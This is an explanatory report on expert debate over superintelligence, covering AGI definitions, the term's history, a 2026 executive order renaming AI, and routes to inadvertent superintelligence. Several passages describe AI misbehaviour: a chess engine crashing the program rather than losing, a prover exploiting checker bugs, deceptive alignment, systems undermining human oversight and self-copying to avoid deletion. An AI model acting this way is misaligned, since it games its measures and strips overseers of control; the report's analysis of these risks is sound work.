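# Do Experts Take Superintelligence Scenarios Seriously?

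## What a superintelligence scenario claims

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some AI researchers think someone could build one, possibly within years and possibly unintentionally, and that people might then lose control of it, with results as bad as human extinction. Others think the idea is too far-fetched to spend time on. The debate is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because participants use the same words for different machines, and partly because "the scenario" combines several claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

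### Three machines and the words for them

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of people "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition depends only on what the intellect can do. As *AI as IA* (2025) points out, Bostrom left open how it would work and whether it would have any conscious experience.

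The chess engine Stockfish plays better than any human but can do nothing else. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sorted AI systems by performance, which is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by generality, which is the range of tasks it can handle. They put Stockfish at the top level for performance but classed it as "narrow" in generality. Bostrom allows the phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" for such machines, but "superintelligence" on its own refers to the general kind, and a chess engine is nowhere near that. It is not unusual for a machine to beat everyone at one task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that computers have done so in arithmetic for decades.

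Some AI systems can now prove hard theorems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists among recent AI results a proof about the equations of fluid flow (the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and a single batch of several hundred mathematical manuscripts. A system that does only mathematics belongs in the same category as the chess engine, however deep its theorems are. If it also writes software, drafts letters and plans experiments, it might be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do.

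Two people can agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they may be using different definitions. Morris and colleagues compared nine. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues require a system to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard and divide that adult's mind into ten abilities (reasoning, working memory, vision, speed and so on), each worth a tenth of the score. Only 100% counts as AGI. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories, which they liken to a person with amnesia. A machine could therefore solve a famous open problem, earn more than most office workers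 and still fail their test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point: a system with uneven abilities fails any definition that requires it to match humans in every ability.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which differs from superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point at which machines, without human help, could do any task better than people and at a lower cost. The survey asked respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. The definition doesn't specify how much better the machines must be, so a machine that was only slightly better and cheaper than people at every task would be HLMI but hardly a superintelligence. Because the definition also requires machines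 to be cheaper, a machine that could outthink whole research institutes but cost more to run than they do could be a superintelligence without being HLMI.

HLMI also has an older and weaker meaning. In a questionnaire sent out in 2012 and 2013, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, Vincent Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Dates from that survey and later ones are therefore forecasts for different machines. Grace and colleagues also asked separately about "full automation of labor", which they define by occupations, whereas they define HLMI by tasks.

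Definitions of superintelligence also vary in strictness. Morris and colleagues count a general system as superintelligent if it outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. They add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

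On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their own language. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order did not change existing legal definitions, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. This report sets that usage aside because it covers today's chatbots, which are not what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

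### Misaligned, out of control, catastrophic

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Misalignment differs from incompetence. A chess engine that blunders away its queen is weak, but an engine rewarded for never losing that learns to crash the program whenever its position turns bad is competent and misaligned. The same could happen to the theorem prover if it learned to exploit a bug in an automatic checker that marks its work. Misalignment also differs from misuse, where the machine does what a malicious person wants.

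In both examples the makers notice the problem and fix it. Misalignment alone therefore falls far short of loss of control, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Misalignment could be harder to notice in some systems than in others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review backed by many governments, uses "deceptive alignment" for misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at least initially appears benign.

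The same report distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too fast, opaque or complex for anyone to supervise properly. The passive kind can happen without a misaligned system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, with some justification, that writers often treat misalignment and loss of control as nearly the same thing and often don't define "control".

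An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation recovered. A world in which everybody lives comfortably under machines that nobody can ever again overrule might well qualify, even if nobody died. Usage varies. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explicitly uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. A person who fears permanent disempowerment more than death will give a higher estimate of the risk under the broad definition than under his.

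Losing control of an AI need not lead to catastrophe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) makes this point even about permanent loss of control. For example, a program could copy itself from server to server so that nobody could fully delete it, but do little except waste electricity.

### Five claims

With these terms in hand, the scenario comes apart into five claims:

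1. A superintelligence is possible. People could in principle build one.
2. It could come soon, within a decade or two, say.
3. It could come quickly or unplanned. The step from roughly human ability to far beyond it might take months, perhaps because AI systems do the research that improves AI, or developers might take that step without intending to.
4. It might not be controllable. Its makers might find that they can neither correct it nor switch it off.
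5. The result could be an existential catastrophe.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others, as three invented people show. Marta thinks a superintelligence is possible and would be extremely hard to control, but she expects nobody to build one for two hundred years. Deniz expects a planned and funded project to build one by 2040, and he is confident that its owners will keep control of it. He fears the owners, because a government with such a machine could make its own rule permanent. He rejects the claim about control but accepts the one about catastrophe. Owen expects superintelligence soon and thinks people will lose control of it, but he believes the machines would have little reason to interfere with human life and the world would get by. If a journalist asked all three whether they "take superintelligence seriously", Deniz and Owen, who agree about dates, might well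 say yes, while Marta might well say no even though she agrees with Owen about control.

Real opinion polls have the same problem. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, described how experts viewed loss of control within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and some gave it a modest chance but thought it worth attention because the harm could be so great. Marta and Deniz would both answer "implausible", but for unrelated reasons.

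People at the other end accept every claim on the list. The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In place of the list's single claim about control, MIRI makes separate claims that a superintelligence would very likely act on goals and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Its conclusion is conditional, and MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the disaster, so a person could agree with all of *The Problem* and still put the chance of extinction well below 100%.

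Each claim in the list contains a "could" or a "might", which makes it easy to accept and says little about how likely anyone thinks it is. To get a number, a person has to multiply. Write S for "people build a superintelligence by 2045", L for "they lose control of it" and C for "an existential catastrophe follows". Then the chance of disaster by this route is

P(S) × P(L given S) × P(C given S and L).

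Someone who puts these at 50%, 20% and 50% arrives at 5%. If any one of them were a tenth as large, the answer would be half a percent. The formula has no separate term for speed or lack of planning. They matter because they could make loss of control more likely, but people could also lose control of a machine they built slowly and on purpose. The formula also leaves out the catastrophe Deniz fears, which happens with the machine under firm control. People who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe, often do not say which routes they have counted, or by what date.

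### What "far-fetched" can mean

A critic who calls the scenario far-fetched may mean that superintelligence is impossible. This denies the first claim, and if the critic is right, the other four don't matter. A single working superintelligence would refute this view, and the critic must explain what barrier in physics, computing or the nature of intelligence rules one out.

More often the critic means that the scenario is improbable, and then it matters a great deal which part they mean. A person can think that a superintelligent machine is likely but a catastrophe very unlikely, or that each step is fairly plausible but the whole sequence is unlikely. Evidence about one step may not change the rest of the estimate.

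Marta thinks the danger is real but "too distant" for anyone to work on now. Her position depends on dates, so news about AI progress can undermine it, but not a claim of impossibility. Genewein and colleagues write that over the last decade human-level AGI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete ten-year target for many of the largest AI organisations. That shift is mostly relevant to timing, and to AGI more than to superintelligence. The organisations may also miss their target.

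The last meaning is that nobody can test the scenario. On this view, the scenario concerns a machine that does not exist, and its believers can explain away whatever today's machines do. This is a complaint about the quality of the evidence. If there is really no way to assess the scenario, there is also no way to show that it is improbable. Some critics call it both untestable and improbable, so they need another reason for assigning it a low probability, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom.

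### Who the experts are

"Experts disagree" is true and not very informative, because no single profession covers all five claims.

Machine-learning academics know how the systems work, which methods have failed and how often their field has overpromised. Their training covers less about what determines when a technology arrives or how a society uses it. Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed more of these academics than anyone else, say they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting its progress.

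Researchers inside AI companies have the advantage of seeing unreleased models and experimental results that outsiders never hear about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of what developers know about their products remains proprietary. But these researchers' salaries and shares depend on the technology seeming important, and they usually have a close view of only one company.

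AI safety specialists have spent the most time on the claims about control. They know the arguments, the rejoinders and the experiments in which models misbehave. But few people choose that career if they think the danger is imaginary, so the high level of concern among them partly reflects who joined the field. Self-selection may also affect the views of researchers who set out to build general intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) started from the conjecture that other AI and robotics experts would be more cautious than those researchers in their predictions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

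Philosophers are good at finding the step in an argument that does not follow, and at asking what people should do when the odds are unclear and the stakes enormous. Most have no special knowledge of what next year's models will be able to do. Economists know how earlier technologies spread, what slowed them down and how they affected wages. There is disagreement about how far that experience applies to a machine that can replace researchers as well as factory workers.

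A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate predictions on questions that have since been settled, which most professors don't have. But nobody has a track record on superintelligence. The questions superforecasters were judged on mostly ran for months or a few years and concerned kinds of events that had happened before, such as elections, wars and price changes.

People can also mistake fame for expertise. Gowers holds a Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, and in September 2026 he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He has said openly that he joined without being an expert, because he does not know how worried he ought to be.

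## How "artificial general intelligence" became a professional term

The people who founded AI in the 1950s wanted machines that could think, and they saw no need for a special name for that goal because "artificial intelligence" already described it. But some participants at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, wanted to call their work "complex information processing", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, predicted that machines would soon "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke".

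### Why the field needed a second name

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the outline of a talk in Shanghai, Wang (2007) recounts that several ambitious projects to build a thinking machine had all failed, and that partly for this reason, mainstream researchers turned in the 1970s and 1980s to special-purpose solutions for particular domains. This was a sensible choice at the time. As the blog New Savanna explains, perception and reasoning turned out to need very detailed procedures, and researchers could gather enough detail only if they kept to a narrow subject. In 1997 this approach produced IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could only play chess.

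Researchers who still wanted to build the machine AI had originally aimed for had two names for it, and both caused problems. "Human-level AI" doesn't specify which tasks the machine must do as well as a person. Deep Blue was already above human level at chess, so the speaker has to add "at everything", or at least "at most things". The phrase also suggests that the machine would reach human ability and then stop improving.

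"Strong AI" was worse, because it already had another meaning. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what people now call AGI, but the philosopher John Searle had used it for the claim, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Using one term for both makes them easy to confuse, though a person can believe that a machine will one day do all of a lawyer's work and also believe that it will have no inner life. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also objected that the term implied calling Deep Blue "weak", which he thought needlessly insulting.

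### Two people coin the same phrase

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in November 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He was mainly worried about weapons factories that could copy themselves. If two hostile countries had such factories, the one that started building up its weapons a single copying cycle after the other would have about half as many, so both would feel pressure to start first.

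Gubrud brought AI into the argument because people slow wars down. They get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes refuse to fight. He thought that machines able to replace human brains would remove these limits even if nanotechnology never worked. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain. They would gather general knowledge, reason with it, and replace people in almost any industrial or military job that requires human intelligence. His definition does not require them to be conscious or resemble a brain, so it avoids the confusion over "strong AI".

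He pointed out that a copy of a trained machine needs no twenty-year education, and that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than those of neurons. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence," he concluded, "is thus probably to surpass human capability." He also discussed the idea that AI systems might improve their own design and escape human control, though the prospect of rival states fighting each other with such technology frightened him more. The first paper known to use the term therefore already included the superintelligence scenario.

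AI researchers seem not to have noticed, and a few years later a small group of them independently came up with the same term. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of chapters by people who still hoped to build broad, human-level AI. Goertzel told an interviewer in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he had to dig around to find enough contributors. The working title was "Real AI". He knew this was "too edgy", since narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

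Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, says he "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. The phrase kept the familiar "AI" and recalled the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He and Pennachin changed the title of their book gradually. When a contributor, Peter Voss, published his chapter online in August 2002 as *Essentials of general intelligence*, the forthcoming book was still called "Real AI", with "New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence" as its subtitle.

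Sources disagree about when Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* came out. Goertzel's post and the book's page on his website both give 2005, which may be when the editors expected it to appear. The publisher's record is more reliable. It dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006 and the e-book to 17 January 2007, and it lists a 2007 copyright, which explains why many people cite the book as 2007.

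Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only "a few years later", when somebody pointed it out to him. Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, a lively but not very reliable retelling, places the discovery in an online discussion around 2005. Gubrud and Goertzel worked near each other in Maryland but did not meet until a 2010 conference on AGI. Goertzel credits Gubrud with the earlier use and claims only to have spread the term, which seems fair to both.

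### From the fringe to the company charter

A workshop, a conference and a journal helped turn a book title into a professional term. Goertzel, Pei Wang and two colleagues held the first AGI workshop in May 2006, according to the technology site web3.lu, and the first AGI conference met in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2008. A *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed. The participants knew that their subject could look frivolous to outsiders. In *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, the volume that came out of the workshop, Goertzel and Wang (2007) insisted that the topic was "far from a frivolous one" and a "fit and proper subject for serious science", which editors in established fields rarely need to say.

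Legg remembers the period in much the same way. He told the journalist Cade Metz that in about 2007 colleagues took anyone who talked about general AI for an eccentric at best, and at worst for a deluded person who was no scientist. *Artificial general intelligence or AGI a very short history* (2024) repeats Metz's account. The host of Google DeepMind's podcast recalled Legg's phrase "the lunatic fringe". Legg told TIME that he raised such ideas with people because many found them "completely bonkers", and he wanted to see how comfortable they were thinking beyond the current state of the art. Legg's side later did well, and people in that position tend to remember their early isolation vividly, but the editors' defensive tone in 2007 supports his account.

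In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, gave a talk in a conference hall on San Francisco Bay. He began to say that he would discuss different approaches to building something, hesitated, and then said "AGI". A profile of him reposted by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes this as the moment he heard himself state his ambition in public. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so one of the richest firms in the world then owned a company with that ambition.

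OpenAI put the term in its charter, a statement of its founding principles that dates from April 2018, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The charter's definition of AGI is quoted in the last section. Company lawyers then had to define the term too, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. METR also cites a December 2024 press report that the two companies had settled on a financial definition, under which AGI would be a system that could earn about $100 billion in profit.

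The workshops and the journal built a community around the term, but the success of neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, probably did more for its reputation. Once companies with working products said "AGI", professors could say it without embarrassment. *Artificial general intelligence or AGI a very short history* gives a more critical account, in which researchers who had become powerful thanks to data and fast chips saw the term's marketing value. Legg, in this account, was apparently the key person who brought the older tradition of bold promises into the newly successful field.

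### One machine under six definitions

These people all used the term "artificial general intelligence", but they meant very different machines. Suppose, for example, that a company sells a program that works through an ordinary computer. In every desk job, it does more than 90% of the tasks better than 95% of professionals, but it can't do physical work. It also forgets everything overnight, so each morning its users give it written notes about the day before. It costs eight times as much to run as the people it could replace.

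**Voss (2002).** In a chapter published online, Voss defines general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". An AGI must pick up a very wide range of skills on its own and improve its own mental abilities by directing its own learning. By this definition, the desk program is not AGI, because it does excellent work but keeps nothing it learns. The definition covers how a system gets its skills, which most later definitions ignore.

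**Legg and Hutter (2007).** Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter started by gathering what other people had said. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, assembled some seventy definitions. Their own is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In a companion paper on "universal intelligence" they turned this into a formula:

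Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent being tested, and μ is an environment, which can be any setting a computer could simulate in which the agent sees something, acts and receives rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it measures how complicated the environment is. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves its weight. An environment that takes ten bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes twenty. The agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of its expected reward multiplied by the environment's weight.

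This formula is an unusually precise theory of what intelligence is, but it is not much help in deciding whether AGI has arrived. It gives the desk program a score but sets no pass mark for being "an AGI". The program's forgetfulness lowers its score in environments where rewards depend on something it learned long before, while its running cost makes no difference. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. The weighting also favours very simple environments, which may have little to do with what anybody wants from a machine in an office.

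**OpenAI (2018).** A program that can only do desk work might fall short of the charter's "most economically valuable work", since bricklaying and nursing are economically valuable too. That depends on whether OpenAI counts jobs, hours or wages. It is also debatable whether a program that needs a briefing every morning is "highly autonomous", as the charter requires. The definition sets no limit on the program's price. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI used to include physical skills, but people dropped them when robots kept failing at simple manual tasks. AGI came to mean whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which is a standard the desk program comes much closer to meeting.

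**DeepMind (2023).** Morris and colleagues, whose paper the last section introduced, replaced the yes-or-no question with five grades: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, so a program that beats nineteen in twenty professionals would be an Expert AGI. But they count learning new skills among the tasks that matter, so the program's forgetting could lower its grade. How much depends on the list of tasks, and the paper has no such list. It also doesn't set how many tasks a system must handle before it stops being narrow.

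On the test from Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), the program scores zero for storing new memories, so it fails, like the amnesiac in their example. Its users' notes don't change the result, however good they are.

**The LEAP panel (2026).** LEAP is a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters. For its spring 2026 questions, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The benchmark is how professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't move if people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

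The desk program is skilled enough to count as AGI but too expensive. If its maker cut the price by three-eighths, it would qualify without being able to do anything new. For somebody forecasting effects on jobs, price matters as much as skill. The definition is still somewhat ambiguous. A footnote in the same post describes the test as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different and in one respect much harder standard.

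### "A very good marketing slogan"

Critics say these differences show that the term doesn't refer to anything definite. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility is part of why they are poor at long-term planning. In her view, AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research when the term caught on, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on things like chess. She notes that some of that narrow work later helped machines become more capable in general.

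In a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the goal of building artificial general intelligence. He asked why an engineer would want to copy human intelligence when she could build the best possible translator or the best possible driver. Nobody cares whether an excellent self-driving car would also make a good babysitter. The question was reasonable in 2022, but companies have since found that a single general model trained on enormous amounts of text can translate, write software and do mathematics, often better than programs built for one of those jobs. Training a model broadly turned out to be an easy way to make it skilled, at least for work done in words and symbols, though Pinker's point has held up better for cars.

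Another complaint is that people change the definition when it suits them. Legg announced on social media that AGI was not far off, defining it as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses him of "a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two of them had publicly discussed a year earlier. The definition matters when interpreting Legg's best-known forecast. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. More recently, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for machines that also match exceptional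 human achievements, such as new scientific theories, and expects it three to six years later. Although the percentage and year are the same in both forecasts, it is hard to tell whether he is predicting the same kind of machine.

Goertzel defended the term in 2011 but conceded that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a completely clear idea what "intelligence" means. He kept the term because some systems are plainly more general than others, and people need a way to talk about that difference. Mitchell, who is often sceptical of grand claims about AI, thinks researchers took up the term to get back to their field's original aim. Morris answered the charge of vagueness by offering a definition that people could test against what systems do, and she says readers valued it for being practical.

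The charge that AGI is a marketing term fits companies' use of it, such as a contract that equates AGI with $100 billion in profit, better than it fits the term's origin. Goertzel and Legg lost credibility when they started to use it, which makes marketing an unlikely motive. The term's vagueness is a real problem for anyone who has to fix a date, enforce a contract or write a law. Pei Wang, the workshop organiser, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". The vagueness matters much less to the question of whether people could build a machine that far surpasses them at nearly everything, since such a machine would satisfy almost any proposed definition.

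### From AGI to "Super Intelligence"

As company leaders came to treat AGI as close, many began to discuss what would follow it. Legg's scale runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. He used "superintelligence" more or less as Bostrom does. Giella quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that people could keep control of something "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

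President Trump used "super intelligence" differently, as a new name for AI itself. He had disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he told an audience that AI was "not artificial, it's genius". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes what followed. In December 2025 Trump tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened an online poll with other options, including "extreme intelligence", and three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the new name was "Super Intelligence". The next day Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out in the military news outlet Defense One that this was already a technical term.

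Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. It commits the executive branch to using "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits, and says the branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". The stated reason is that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

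The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law: a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition contains nothing about surpassing people, and it covers spam filters, programs that suggest films, and the chess engine Stockfish.

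"Super intelligence" may also get a legal definition. The order requires the president's science adviser to propose legislative language for one, possibly with changes to the statutory definition of AI, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as sixty days, which ran out on 28 November.

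Some company heads adopted the new name quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on Meta's next earnings call. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it.

Both meanings are now in use in Washington. On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech at the United Nations, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive lawmakers wanted to ban superintelligence. They meant one advanced type of AI, but under the order's definition their ban would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in December that Congress would keep the old distinction and use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached, or nearly reached,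 "the high bar of super intelligence".

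## What it means to create superintelligence inadvertently

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence will have an easier time if companies can only build one on purpose. Some AI researchers think a company could also do it inadvertently, which means building a superintelligent system, or one with goals or powers its makers did not choose, without intending that result. This could happen in four quite different ways:

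1. A training run produces a much more capable model than its developers planned.
2. AI systems that do AI research bring about further progress that nobody decided on.
3. A company builds a superintelligence deliberately, but the system acquires goals nobody chose.
4. A system gains access or freedom of action that its makers did not mean to give it.

A superintelligence that came from unplanned capability or runaway research would surprise its makers. They could also expect the machine for years and still not get what they wanted, if it had goals they did not choose or access they did not plan.

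### Trained first, tested afterwards

An engineer who writes a payroll program can usually point to the line that calculates overtime. Nobody can point to such a line in a modern AI model, which consists of billions of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that the model's output scores better on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make whatever led to a high score more likely. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the scoring, but they don't install abilities one at a time, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

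The tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar case at Anthropic, which ran a 24-hour review of its model Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it more widely as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). The most worrying behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored use.

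### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. They collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain size and then rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of whole answers right. At 90% per digit it gets 35% right, and at 98% it gets 82%. The model's underlying skill improves steadily, but its score on whole answers rises suddenly. Schaeffer and his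 colleagues found that the jumps appeared mostly under all-or-nothing marking schemes like this one.

This was a good point about measurement, but it settled less than people sometimes suppose. Often the whole answer has to be right, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. A smoother measure helps a forecaster only if she thought of it beforehand, and there is no measure at all for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

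Newer work suggests that some jumps in ability are real, at least in small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of five sizes, with ten versions of each size that had different random starting values. Certain abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which earlier words in a text matter for the task. The paper also cites a finding that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail at it entirely, depending on their random starting values. Two training runs with the same plan can therefore produce models with different abilities.

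Abrupt changes can still be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tried to predict when each would acquire "induction", the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A simpler component always has to form first. The time at which it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect), typically with a lead time of about 15% of the training run. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, this sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. A stricter rule that combined several signs gave no false alarms. The method works only for abilities that researchers have already named and whose precursors they understand, so it does not cover the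 unforeseen abilities that worry people most.

Large commercial models are harder still to predict. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which summarises earlier research, test scores often follow simple formulas under controlled conditions, but those trends frequently break in realistic settings. One reason is that further training after the main run can bring out latent abilities.

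### More capability than planned

Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best recent example of unplanned capability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in test scores over the company's previous best model. The gains included an ability to find security flaws in software, which led Anthropic to restrict the model to selected organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

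Opinions differ on how surprising this was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post based on an index that combines many tests, argued that Anthropic had progressed much faster than usual. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model fitted the existing trend given its size and the time elapsed, but had crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills became "quite scary". His description seems the most useful, because a model can be roughly as capable overall as a forecaster expected and still be able to do something its developers had not prepared for.

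OpenAI was in a similar position that summer. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability under its own risk rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then had to extend its monitoring, and many uses of Astra remained paused until they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI (2026) later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

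These cases fall far short of accidental superintelligence. Eight months' progress in two months shocks a security team, but it would make a model better than the best humans at nearly everything only if the model was already close to that level.

### Progress nobody decided on

There is no known example of automated research going further than the people who started it intended, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a company asks its AI agents to make training cheaper. They succeed, and the company spends the savings on more experiments, which the agents also run. The next model is better at research, so it gets a larger share of the work. Two years later the company has a superintelligence that nobody decided to build.

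A loop that no human notices seems unlikely, because somebody would still have to pay for the chips and electricity. More plausibly, managers would approve every step without ever discussing where the steps lead.

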